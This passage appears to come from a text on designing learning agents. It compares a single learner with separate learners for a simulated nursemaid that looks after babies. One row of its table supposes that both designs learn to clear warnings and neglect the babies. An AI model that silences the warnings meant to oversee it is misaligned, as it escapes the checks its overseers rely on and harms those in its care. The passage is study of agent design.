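| The single learner does as well in every condition | a single objective, at least for a job of this size |
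| The filter helps both designs on the busy day | managing attention, whatever the number of objectives |
| Both designs clear warnings and neglect the babies | neither design, until the designer protects the warnings |

If the separate learners won, testing a single network that predicted the three scores separately and then added them up would help to explain why. If this network did as well as the separate learners, the nursemaid would need separate records of its concerns but not separate learners.

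Each design might also do better on a different measure. Suppose the separate learners lost two fewer babies in 100 days but left injuries untreated for 300 minutes longer. Choosing between the designs would then require deciding how many minutes of untreated injury are as bad as losing a baby. The experimenter should decide that before seeing the results, or report both measures and leave the choice to whoever runs the nursery.
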